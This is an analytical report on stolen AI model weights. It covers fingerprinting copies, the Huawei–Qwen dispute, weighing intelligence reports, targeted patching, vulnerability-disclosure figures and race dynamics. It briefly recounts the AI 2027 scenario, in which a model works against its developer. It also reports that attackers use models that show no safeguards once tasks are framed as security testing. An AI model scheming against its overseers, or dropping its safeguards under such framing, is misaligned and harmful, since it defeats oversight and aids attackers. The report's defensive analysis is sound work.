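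Zhang describes a real case that worked in much the same way. Investigators caught the makers of Llama3-V copying another model, MiniCPM, by asking Llama3-V to read rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing. Such evidence distinguishes copying from distillation better than general resemblance does, because a distiller is unlikely to have asked the secret questions.

But the developer has to plant the marks before the theft, and the investigator has to be able to question the suspect model. Questioning it is simple if the rival offers it to the public. If the model runs only inside a military network, an agency would need a spy or a break-in. Zeng and colleagues also consider output-based tests fragile, because further training or even a change to the model's standing instructions can disrupt them. And a match is only as trustworthy as the person who presents it; *SELF*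 (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) lists false ownership claims among the weaknesses of existing fingerprints.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Both companies had published their weights, so investigators could examine both models, which they could not do after a secret theft. Anyone could download Qwen, so the accusation was of plagiarism rather than espionage.

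*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measured the spread of the numbers in each of four tables of weights from every layer of a model, and plotted how that spread changed from the first layer to the last. It then calculated how closely the curves from different models correlated. Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, whereas most pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The paper concluded that Huawei had enlarged Qwen2.5-14B and trained it further.

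Huawei's research lab denied this the next day, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the technology site TMTPost. Huawei replied that it had used open-source components and had licensed and labelled them properly, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The notice is fair evidence that Huawei reused Alibaba's code, but a company can reuse another company's code without using its weights.

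The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. A correlation of 0.927 measures how alike the curves are, not the probability of copying. Estimating that probability would require knowing how often unrelated models score that high, and twelve models make only 66 pairs. Even among models from one developer, Alibaba's Qwen family, Yoon and colleagues found correlations from 0.4 to 0.9. Zeng and colleagues warn that measures of this type may produce false positives. The test reduces billions of numbers to four short curves, and similar design choices might be enough to make those curves alike.

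None of this clears Huawei. HonestAGI's method did identify several models known to come from others, including one that Alibaba had enlarged in the way HonestAGI suspected Huawei of using. Zhang, whose test is stricter, lists Pangu's origin as unclear. HonestAGI's paper has since disappeared from GitHub, where it was first posted.

### Resemblance without theft

An agency that can't access the weights may have to judge by behaviour, such as the rival's model answering like the American one or a hacking campaign that suddenly looks much more skilful. This may suggest that the rival is running something like the stolen model, but theft is only one of several explanations.

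Distillation is the most obvious way a rival's model could come to resemble an American one without theft of the weights. Developers also train on much of the same public text, so their models can pick up the same phrases and mistakes. And rivals make progress of their own. Chinese models normally trail American ones by four to eight months, so a Chinese model that matches a seven-month-old American one needs no special explanation. If it matched an unreleased model within weeks, theft would be more plausible.

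The US government's accusations of July 2026 show how easily these explanations get mixed up. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model 'Theft'* reports that on 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that officials were "finding watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones. In AI research, a watermark is a signal that a developer deliberately hides in a model's text or weights. Finding one in the weights of a Chinese model would be strong evidence of copying.

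Press accounts of the interview describe no such finding. They don't identify the watermark, the developer that planted it or the test that found it, and they cite no published evidence. He may have used the word "watermark" loosely. Even a real watermark in a model's text might carry over to another model trained on that text, so finding one would be at least as consistent with distillation as with theft of the weights.

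Bessent went on to explain that by theft he meant distillation. The next day he threatened sanctions over "industrial-scale" distillation (Güldoğan, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*, 2026). Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports the administration's specific charge, that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model. Asia Times quotes the charge as "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled", where "information" could mean anything from account records to an informant. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. These public statements contain an accusation of distillation but nothing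 that supports a claim of stolen weights.

### When two reports count as one

Unlike the developer's logs, informants and intercepted messages can provide evidence about whether the rival can run the copy and what the rival uses it for. But both can easily mislead. An engineer who writes "we have Claude running" might mean a stolen copy, a fraudulent account or a distilled imitation. Informants repeat rumours, and some invent things for money. A rival might also plant a message to find out who is listening.

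Agencies usually deal with this by looking for a second source. Each independent report multiplies the odds of theft by its likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the report is if the theft happened than if it did not. For the better source in the earlier example, the ratio is 60% to 5%, or 12, so its report turns even odds into 12 to 1, the same probability of 0.92 as before. A second, independent report with the same ratio raises the odds to 144 to 1, a probability of 0.99.

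If the second agency is only repeating what the first one heard, it would send its report whether or not the story was true. The second report's likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 0.92.

| Probability of theft before any report | After one report | After two independent reports | After two reports from one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
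| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

Partial overlap between sources weakens the second report nearly as much as full overlap. Suppose two agencies have different informants, but a forged document that fooled the first would have a 50% chance of fooling the second. The second agency has a 60% chance of reporting a real theft, so once the first has reported, the second report's likelihood ratio is 1.2 instead of 12. The two reports together give a probability of only 0.94. An analyst therefore needs to ask how likely the second report would be if the first were wrong.

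It also matters which claim the reports support. Raising the probability of the first link from 0.9 to 0.99 raises that of the whole chain only from 0.30 to 0.33, while raising the last link from 0.6 to 0.9 would bring it to 0.45.

### The Iraq estimate

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies jointly judged with high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, search teams found only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The Senate Intelligence Committee and the Silberman-Robb presidential commission reported on the intelligence failure in July 2004 and March 2005, respectively.

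The claim that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories came almost entirely from one defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and refused American officers direct access to him. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency nevertheless circulated almost 100 reports based on what he said, and the commission concluded that he had made the story up. A second defector had seemed to confirm the story. The agency labelled him a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his information, and the estimate used it.

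A hundred reports from one man are only as reliable as he is. Analysts might have been more suspicious if they hadn't already been convinced that Iraq had the weapons. Their belief was reasonable, because inspectors had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than the agencies had thought. The commission found that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof and wanted evidence that Iraq was unarmed. When they found little sign of weapons, they attributed this to Iraqi skill at hiding them.

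The assumption also affected what they saw. Analysts inferred that Iraq had become more active because satellite images seemed to show more suspicious truck traffic at possible chemical weapons sites. The apparent increase was partly due to the agencies photographing those sites more often. The Senate committee also described a mistake it called layering, in which analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying over the earlier doubts. In the chain above, this would mean treating each 0.8 as a 1 before moving to the next link.

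### Whether assuming theft creates the same bias

A developer can follow the advice to assume its weights have been stolen without believing that they have, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. The assumption becomes dangerous when analysts also start from it in assessing whether a theft happened.

An analyst who already puts the probability that a rival has the weights at 0.9 will find almost any report convincing. The poorer source in the earlier example raised planners' estimate from 0.5 to only 0.75, but the same report would raise this analyst's to 0.96. That result is reasonable if evidence supports the 0.9. For stolen weights, the 0.9 would rest mostly on rivals' abilities, with no confirmed case to support it. Analysts in 2002 at least knew that Iraq had once had chemical weapons and used them.

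Other conditions are similar to those of 2002. The suspected thief would hide the copy, so an analyst can explain away any lack of evidence. A developer that expects theft will search its logs more closely and find more odd transfers, just as analysts saw more trucks when they had more satellite photographs. Distillation also makes models resemble each other, so an analyst who wants signs of resemblance will find plenty.

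An official can also easily mistake an analyst's starting assumption for new evidence. Suppose an analyst starts out 90% sure that a rival has stolen the weights, finds nothing informative, and tells the government that theft is 90% likely. An official who starts at 50% and takes the 90% as a measure of the new evidence will move to 90%, although there is no new evidence.

To prevent this, agencies can report the strength of the evidence for each link in the argument separately from the conclusion, and say which reports share a source. Officials can then apply their own starting probability once. Developers can help by searching a period before the model existed as thoroughly as the period of the suspected theft, and comparing the number of unexplained transfers in each. If the numbers are about the same, the transfers are poor evidence that anyone took the weights.

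## Patching and detection aimed at the stolen model

Suppose the evidence leaves officials fairly sure that a rival has a copy. The developer still has the original, so it can run the model itself, see which software flaws the rival is likely to find, and get those fixed first. This is targeted patching, and it has six steps:

1. Identify the stolen version. The developer compares the reported date and files with its archive, which has to include old versions and internal ones that it never sold.
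2. Run that version over the software that needs protecting. The developer should switch off the model's refusals, as a thief would, and give it a hacker's usual tools. One run isn't enough, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may find different flaws each time.
3. Rank the flaws by how many runs found them and how much damage each could do.
4. Fix the flaws at the top of the list. This work falls to whoever maintains the software, which is rarely the company that built the model.
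5. Check that the machines at risk have installed the fixes.
6. Watch for the model's habits. The developer can let the model attack a test network, record which commands it tries and in what order, and help network defenders spot the same pattern.

Only the first step depends on intelligence about the theft. Defenders who assume a theft has happened can carry out the other steps on whichever model they think a thief would want most. The value of the intelligence therefore depends on how much better patching and detection work when defenders use the version that was stolen.

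### How far two searches overlap

The rival doesn't get a list of flaws with the weights. It has to run the model and see what turns up, just as the defender does. Let p be the share of runs that find a particular flaw. If the attacker makes m independent runs and the defender makes n, the chance that the attacker finds the flaw and the defender misses it is:

> [1 − (1 − p)ᵐ] × (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the attacker and the defender each do 30 runs. If 10% of runs find the flaw, the attacker has a 96% chance of finding it and the defender has a 4% chance of missing it, so the chance that both happen is about 4%. If only 1% of runs find it, the attacker has a 26% chance of finding it, but the defender has a 74% chance of missing it, so the chance that both happen rises to 19%.

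| Share of runs that find the flaw | Attacker finds it and defender misses it, 30 runs each | The same, if the defender makes 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | Almost 0% |
| 2% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 19% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2% |

With equal effort, the worst flaws for the defender are those that about 2% of runs find. The attacker seldom finds anything much rarer.

These percentages are less reassuring when a program has many obscure flaws. If a program had 100 flaws that each turn up in 10% of runs and 1,000 that each turn up in 1%, the attacker would find about 356 of them, and the defender would have missed about 197 of those. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) gives a reason to expect a mix like this. It models flaw discovery as a power law, in which finds become rarer over time but never quite stop, so some flaws come to light only after a very long search.

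If the defender made 300 runs instead of 30, the number of flaws that the attacker found and the defender missed would fall from 197 to about 13. American defenders probably have enough computing power for this, given their country's advantage in chips, but somebody would have to check everything the extra runs turned up.

The calculation assumes that the rival doesn't modify its copy. A thief who wants a hacking tool has good reason to train the copy further on hacking, after which the two models would find the same flaws at different rates. Suppose retraining raises the share of runs that find a certain flaw from 1% to 10% for the attacker, while the defender's original stays at 1%. With 30 runs each, the chance that only the attacker finds the flaw rises from 19% to 71%. The defender would need 300 runs to reduce that chance to about 5%. A developer could prepare by retraining its own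 copy in the ways a thief might and checking how much the list of flaws changes.

Defenders also don't need an exact match if they have a stronger model. If the stolen model finds a flaw in 1% of runs and its successor finds it in 5%, the attacker has a 6% chance of finding the flaw before a defender using the successor, compared with 19% against a defender using the stolen version. Knowing which version was stolen therefore matters most when it is stronger than any model the defenders are running, or looks for different flaws.

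### How often different searchers find the same flaw

Long before stolen models became a concern, researchers measured how often people searching for flaws find the same ones. They wanted to know how likely others are to find a flaw that a government keeps secret. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated that others would find about 6% of flaws within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*.

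Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used a larger set of flaws and found a rediscovery rate of 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for recent Android flaws. These figures replace the 15% to 20% given in the first version, which they revised after acknowledging two mistakes. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

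These rates are a poor guide to how often two copies of one model would find the same flaw. The people in the studies had different skills and methods, and the data would miss any attacker who found a flaw and kept quiet. If 30 runs of a model had only a 12.7% chance of finding a flaw, each run would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of finding it.

Studies of human searchers suggest which flaws two of them are likely to find independently. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) compared development versions of Chromium and Firefox with the stable versions that most people use. Flaws in the development versions seemed easier to find, so developers probably catch many of the easy ones before release. The paper also notes that a slow fix gives other people more time to find the same flaw.

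Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its Claude models gives some indication of how often AI models find the same flaw more than once. In November 2026 it had 7,349 entries, of which about 1,650 were duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If that definition holds, more than a fifth of the entries repeat something Claude had already found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review from a company that sells data on software flaws, instead treats the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. Anthropic's definition fits the idea that related models keep finding the same flaws, although the ledger doesn't show how many runs lie behind each entry.

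### What an exact copy of the opponent is worth

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a player gains from knowing its opponent's exact program. In four programming games, five AI models each wrote a program to beat a fixed opponent and revised it over five rounds. In the first condition, a model saw only the rules. In the second, it also saw a reconstruction of the opponent's program, which another AI model had worked out by watching that program play. In the third, it saw the real source code.

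All five models won more often with the reconstruction than with the rules alone, and more often still with the real code. The weaker models gained the most. The stronger ones worked out good strategies in later rounds anyway, so their advantage from the inside information shrank.

If the same pattern holds in software defence, a list of flaws the stolen model is likely to find would help a small hospital more than a company like Microsoft, which can search for flaws itself. Since the imperfect reconstructions helped, defenders might get some of the benefit from a model closely related to the stolen one.

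The comparison is limited because the opponents were programs of at most a few hundred lines that didn't adapt, hide their strategy or react to probing. Rahmani and colleagues warn that real opponents may do so, and a state with a stolen model could. The source code of a game program also largely determines what it will do in a given position, whereas a model's weights determine what it is capable of and its operators choose the targets and instructions.

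Another result from the same work is more directly relevant to whether the version matters. In the main experiment, models tried to reconstruct hidden programs from the programs' behaviour. Gemma 4 31B attempted every program five times, and the experiment also compared twelve models with one another. In the game BattleSnake, Gemma's five attempts largely agreed on which programs were hard to reconstruct, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would be perfect agreement). Different models agreed less, at 0.51. Three of the other four games showed the same tendency, but in two of those three even Gemma's attempts agreed only weakly. In the fourth, Halite, different models agreed with each other more than Gemma's attempts did.

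Rerunning a task with the same model can predict that model's results better than running it with a different one, but on some tasks neither predicts much. Hunting for software flaws may be no more like BattleSnake than like Halite.

A rival with identical weights but better tools might find flaws that the developer's own runs miss. When Rahmani and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 different tools and let it reason for longer, its average error on the reconstruction task fell by 47%.

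### Found flaws and fixed flaws

Defenders have already tried something close to targeted patching, though not in response to a theft. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave its Mythos Preview model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, before models with similar skills became widely available. In the first month, the organisations found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

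Some organisations fixed flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150. Companies using Claude Security, which scans a customer's own code, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They did so with Opus 4.7, a generally available model less capable than Mythos Preview. These organisations had staff who could change the code themselves.

Patching has been much slower in open-source software. Volunteers maintain much of it, and Anthropic has to check its findings, report them and wait for fixes. The May column in the next table combines Anthropic's update with dashboard figures that Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November column comes from the current version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

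| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over five months, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number still without one tripled. Maintainers patched about 100 a month. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, whereas open-weight models catch up with the frontier in months.

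Not everything in the backlog needs fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check, often because the maintainers had asked for them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports and decided that 19 were not security flaws and six were low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The outside firms that check Anthropic's findings confirmed 94% of those they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix.

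VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them added since September. Its count is lower than Anthropic's, probably because it uses the public ledger, which contains less than a fifth of the findings and which Anthropic updates in batches. Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers have patched fewer than 2% of the possible flaws.

VulnCheck also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. That is a good reason not to treat every find as an emergency, but the count excludes unnoticed exploitation, and a careful state is likely to go unnoticed.

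The Glasswing figures show that finding flaws no longer limits defenders. Anthropic said in May that the limit was now verifying, reporting and patching them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, although serious flaws took only two weeks to patch on average. In October Anthropic was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

The dashboard tracks patches only until their release, so it doesn't show how many users have installed them. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Lohn (2026) considers installing a patch harder than writing one. Many organisations wait to install patches because some systems are hard to restart and a faulty update occasionally crashes the computers it was meant to protect. Meanwhile, attackers can develop an attack from the patch, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox's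 fixes. Naming the stolen model shortens these delays only if it persuades people to accept more disruption.

### What confirmation adds

Confirmation can still help defenders decide what to fix first. Suppose they know of 1,000 flaws and can fix only 200 before the rival attacks. The stolen model finds each of 200 flaws in 10% of runs and each of the other 800 in 1%. An attacker who makes 30 runs would find about 400 flaws. If the defenders fix 200 at random, about 320 of those the attacker finds remain exploitable. If they fix the 200 that the stolen model finds most often, about 208 do.

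Defenders get this benefit only if they rank the flaws with the stolen model or one that finds much the same flaws. They can often do this without intelligence about the theft. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that the company made Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, available in Claude Security in August 2026. If a rival had stolen Mythos Preview, defenders who already scanned with Mythos 5 might learn little by switching back.

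Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, goes further and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, most good models would produce similar lists of flaws, and the stolen version would hardly matter. Mozilla's experience is evidence against this, since Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6 had. But the two models examined different releases of Firefox, and the comparison comes from Anthropic.

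Confirmation would help most if the rival stole a model that the developer has not released, because other defenders, however cautious, can't use it to scan for flaws. Confirmation might persuade the developer to run the model over other companies' software or give those companies early access. It could also persuade a government to pay for more people to check and fix flaws, or a hospital to shut down a system for an update it would otherwise postpone for months.

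If a report of theft turns out to be wrong, patching in response to it does limited harm. The flaws it fixed were real either way, so the main loss is the delay to other fixes. Targeted patching therefore has a low action threshold in the earlier calculation, and a developer can sensibly start when it thinks a theft is merely plausible.

### When the thief takes a list

Two earlier thefts involved hacking tools, which amount to a list of known methods. The NSA had built EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. According to press accounts, the agency warned Microsoft after learning that someone had taken the tool. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April, and on 12 May the WannaCry worm used it to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers worldwide.

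Microsoft knew exactly which flaw to fix and had released the fix 59 days before the WannaCry attack. WannaCry still spread because many organisations had not installed the fix. Better knowledge of the theft would have protected them only if it had led them to install it sooner.

The security company FireEye announced in December 2020 that state-backed hackers had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences. It published several hundred rules for detecting the tools and a list of the known flaws that clients should patch first. FireEye could do this because it had all the tools and knew what each one did.

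If a thief steals a list of software vulnerabilities, defenders can fix or block each one, and the list is then useless against anyone who has installed the fixes. Defenders can't neutralize a stolen model this way, because it can find new vulnerabilities. The rival can point it at software written after the theft, give it better tools, or retrain it. The developer therefore has to keep searching for vulnerabilities until the copy no longer gives the rival an advantage.

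A thief who steals a model's weights might also steal the developer's list of unpatched software flaws. Lohn told the commission that AI companies hold a backlog of thousands of new flaws, which makes the companies "even more enticing targets". Anthropic's backlog includes flaws that it has confirmed but not yet reported, because it lacks the staff. A rival with that list could skip the search for flaws and much of the work of confirming them.

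The list would also be easier to steal than the weights. It is tiny by comparison, so a company that watches for very large transfers might not notice it leaving. Staff also have to share it with outside reviewers and maintainers, whereas few people need to handle the weights. Anthropic's public ledger does not pose this risk, because it shows only a date and a hash until a maintainer receives the report. The hash is a string of characters calculated from the report's details, and it lets outsiders check later that Anthropic has not changed those details.

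An agency that hears of a theft should therefore ask whether the thief also took the backlog of unfixed flaws. Confirming that would help defenders more than confirming that the thief took the weights. They would know every flaw the rival had obtained without having to run the model, but they would still need the same overworked maintainers to fix them.

### Recognising the model, and attackers who don't need it

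Defenders who watch for the stolen model's characteristic behaviour might catch intrusions through flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Behaviour can reveal a good deal about a program. In RevengeBench, models watched a hidden program play and tested its reactions, which let them close between 34% and 72% of the gap between a simple starting program and the hidden one. But a network defender sees the combined behaviour of a model, its instructions and the hacking software around it, and the rival can change any of the three.

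ARTEX, an open-source hacking tool released in the summer of 2026, shows why it is difficult to detect the use of a particular model. It directs AI agents through a break-in but has no model of its own. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it works with Claude and GPT as well as Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi. Its activity on a network is conspicuous, so defenders may be able to recognise ARTEX fairly easily without being able to tell which model it is using.

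The FBI's 13 November 2026 alert about ARTEX contains the best evidence against building defences around one stolen model. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that Chinese models were the most common on the copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI's explanation was that the models are cheap and capable enough, and show no visible safeguards when the user describes the work as security testing. Anyone can download models like these, so the attackers had no need to steal weights.

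Some of the attacks went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attackers used ARTEX to take personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Microsoft has linked Chinese state-backed hackers to another ARTEX attack on the software company ConnectWise, which gave access to the systems of more than 2,250 customers. Greig also describes Amazon's finding that Chinese-linked groups were using ARTEX to steal login keys for AI services, then using the stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys. A stolen key lets them use a closed model without its weights, at least until the provider blocks the key.

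Many of these attacks did not depend on finding obscure flaws. The FBI says ARTEX is good at breaking into systems that companies neglect, such as supplier portals and old services. Lohn likewise blames most of the earlier intrusions on basic lapses like default passwords and logins without two-factor authentication. A defender who fixes only the flaws the stolen model finds in source code would leave all of these weaknesses open.

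The alert is weaker evidence about what a state would do with stolen weights. It covers one tool, and analysts could examine only the copies they found. A state would be foolish to connect a stolen frontier model to a well-known hacking tool on an exposed server, and would more likely save it for targets that cheaper models can't break into. But the ConnectWise case shows that state-backed hackers use ordinary tools when those are good enough.

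For most organisations, putting basic protections in place and installing updates promptly should come before working through any list of vulnerabilities drawn from a stolen model. Targeted patching makes more sense for the makers of widely used software and for the operators of systems so valuable that a state would risk revealing its copy to get into them, such as power grids and military networks.

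## Changing the pace of development, releases and safety work

Patching limits what a rival can do with a stolen model. The developer also has to decide how fast to build its next model, how much safety work to do on it, and who may use the model that was stolen. These choices depend on its lead over the rival, measured in time. A theft cuts that lead at once, but some or all of it may return.

Suppose a developer is 8 months ahead when the rival copies a model that the developer finished a month earlier. The rival takes another month to get it running, so the lead falls to 2 months. After that, the lead depends on whether the rival can improve the copy.

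| What the rival can do with the copy | Lead 6 months later | Lead 12 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Run it but not improve it | 8 months | 8 months |
| Build on it at half the developer's pace | 5 months | 8 months |
| Build on it at the developer's pace | 2 months | 2 months |

If the rival can only run the copy, it falls another month behind the developer each month until its own models, which stay 8 months behind, catch up with the copy. A rival that lacks chips or the know-how to build a successor will probably be near the top of the table. A rival with plenty of chips and the developer's research secrets could stay 2 months behind for a long time.

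### The theft of Agent-2

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a theft of this kind in a month-by-month scenario. In mid-2026, a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, is about six months ahead of a Chinese rival, DeepCent. Chinese intelligence expects only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, because the company will notice the theft and tighten its security. Its spies could take the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk stronger defences.

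In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain continues development at full speed after learning that China has stolen its model weights. By January 2027 the company has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its research on algorithms and which it keeps for its own use. China steals the weights in February. An AI system that monitors network traffic notices an odd transfer, and the company's leaders tell the White House. The government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team to prevent another theft. The president also orders cyberattacks on the Chinese company DeepCent, which do little damage, and the United States and China move forces around Taiwan.

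By August, DeepCent has Agent-2 running and has trained it further. It is two months behind OpenBrain and progressing at half the pace, mainly because it lacks chips. The stolen weights explain only part of the narrowing of the gap from six months to two, since a spy had also been passing on research secrets. Each month of lead is also worth more by then, because OpenBrain's AI systems make its algorithmic research 25 times as fast. In two months, it makes about four years of algorithmic progress at the ordinary pace.

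In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. The team wants to stop using it. Others object that DeepCent is only two months behind, so a pause could give China the lead. The theft has made it harder to pause for a safety problem unrelated to China.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and offered the scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation. It isn't evidence of what a real theft would do. It also doesn't help much in estimating the value of knowing about a theft, because OpenBrain discovers the theft almost immediately in every version of the story.

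### How long to wait

An invented example can separate the effect of the theft from the effect of knowing about it. A developer can use some of its lead over a rival for extra safety work before it moves on to a more powerful model. Its lead is 8 months if its weights are safe and 2 months if the rival has stolen them, and it considers the two cases equally likely. Each month of safety work is worth 1 point. If the developer waits longer than its lead, the rival overtakes it and the developer loses 10 points.

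| Choice | Result if there was no theft | Result if there was a theft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 2 months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait 8 months | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | 8 | 2 | 5 |

Without more information, the developer should wait 8 months and accept an even chance that the rival will overtake it. Learning first whether the rival has the weights raises the average payoff from 3 to 5, so the knowledge is worth 2.

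The better of the two fallible sources in the earlier example would be worth the equivalent of 1.05 months of safety work here, about half as much as perfect information. Cutting the wait gains the developer the equivalent of 4 months of safety work if the report of a theft is true, and loses it 6 months if the report is false. The developer should therefore cut the wait once it is more than 60% sure of a theft, compared with 77% for the strong response in the earlier example.

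Assuming theft makes a developer cautious when it plans its defences, but makes it hurry when it plans its release schedule. In this example, it would wait only 2 months, and half the time nothing would have been stolen and it would give up 6 months of safety work needlessly. Confirming a theft would change nothing for this developer, because it already assumes one. Evidence that its weights were safe would be worth 3 months of safety work on average, but agencies can rarely provide that.

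So far the rival's pace has been fixed. Suppose instead that the rival sees the developer hurrying and cuts its own safety work, which raises the risk of an accident that harms both. If this adds 3 to the developer's expected loss, the benefit of discovering a theft falls from 4 to 1, and the value of the knowledge falls from 2 to 0.5. If it adds more than 4, the developer would do better to ignore the report and keep waiting.

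Ignoring the report helps only if the rival doesn't know about it. A rival that learns the developer has discovered the theft will expect the developer to hurry, and may hurry first. If the rival's hurrying lowers the developer's payoff by 6 whatever the developer does, the developer's average payoff is 1 lower than if it had never looked for a theft.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which developers cut corners when they fell behind. A theft leaves the thief less far behind, so if states behave the same way, it could make the thief a little more careful even as it makes the developer less careful.

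### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show that information about competitors can raise the danger for everyone. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

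A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors then worked out the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level, under three conditions. With n teams, the winner's safety level, which can't exceed 1, is:

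- µ / (en) if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own
- x / (en − e + 1) if each team knows only its own capability, x
- Δ / e if everyone knows every team's capability, where Δ is the winner's lead over the runner-up

For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
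|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Development is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. If each team already knows its own capabilities, learning about the others' adds to the danger or makes no difference when the teams are bitter enemies, but can reduce the danger when the rivalry is milder. When capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival knows that it must cut safety to win, while a leader that is far ahead knows that it can be careful and still win.

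A developer can't choose complete ignorance, since it knows roughly how good its own models are. Also, every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model has the same information, whereas a report of theft goes to one side. They did not analyse a theft that only the thief knows about, but we can apply their rules to one. Suppose a theft cuts the developer's lead from 0.8 to 0.2, and the thief knows whether the developer has noticed.

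| Enmity | Chance of disaster without a theft | With a theft the developer hasn't noticed | With a theft the developer knows about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

At an enmity of 1, a developer that hasn't noticed the theft keeps its safety level at 0.8. The thief is only 0.2 less capable, so it can win with a safety level just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster is about 40%. A developer that knows about the theft cuts its safety level to 0.2 to stay in front, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. Knowing is worth 0.2 to the developer, which would otherwise lose the race. At an enmity of 0.5, knowing is worth nothing to the developer, yet the chance of disaster rises by the same 40 percentage points.

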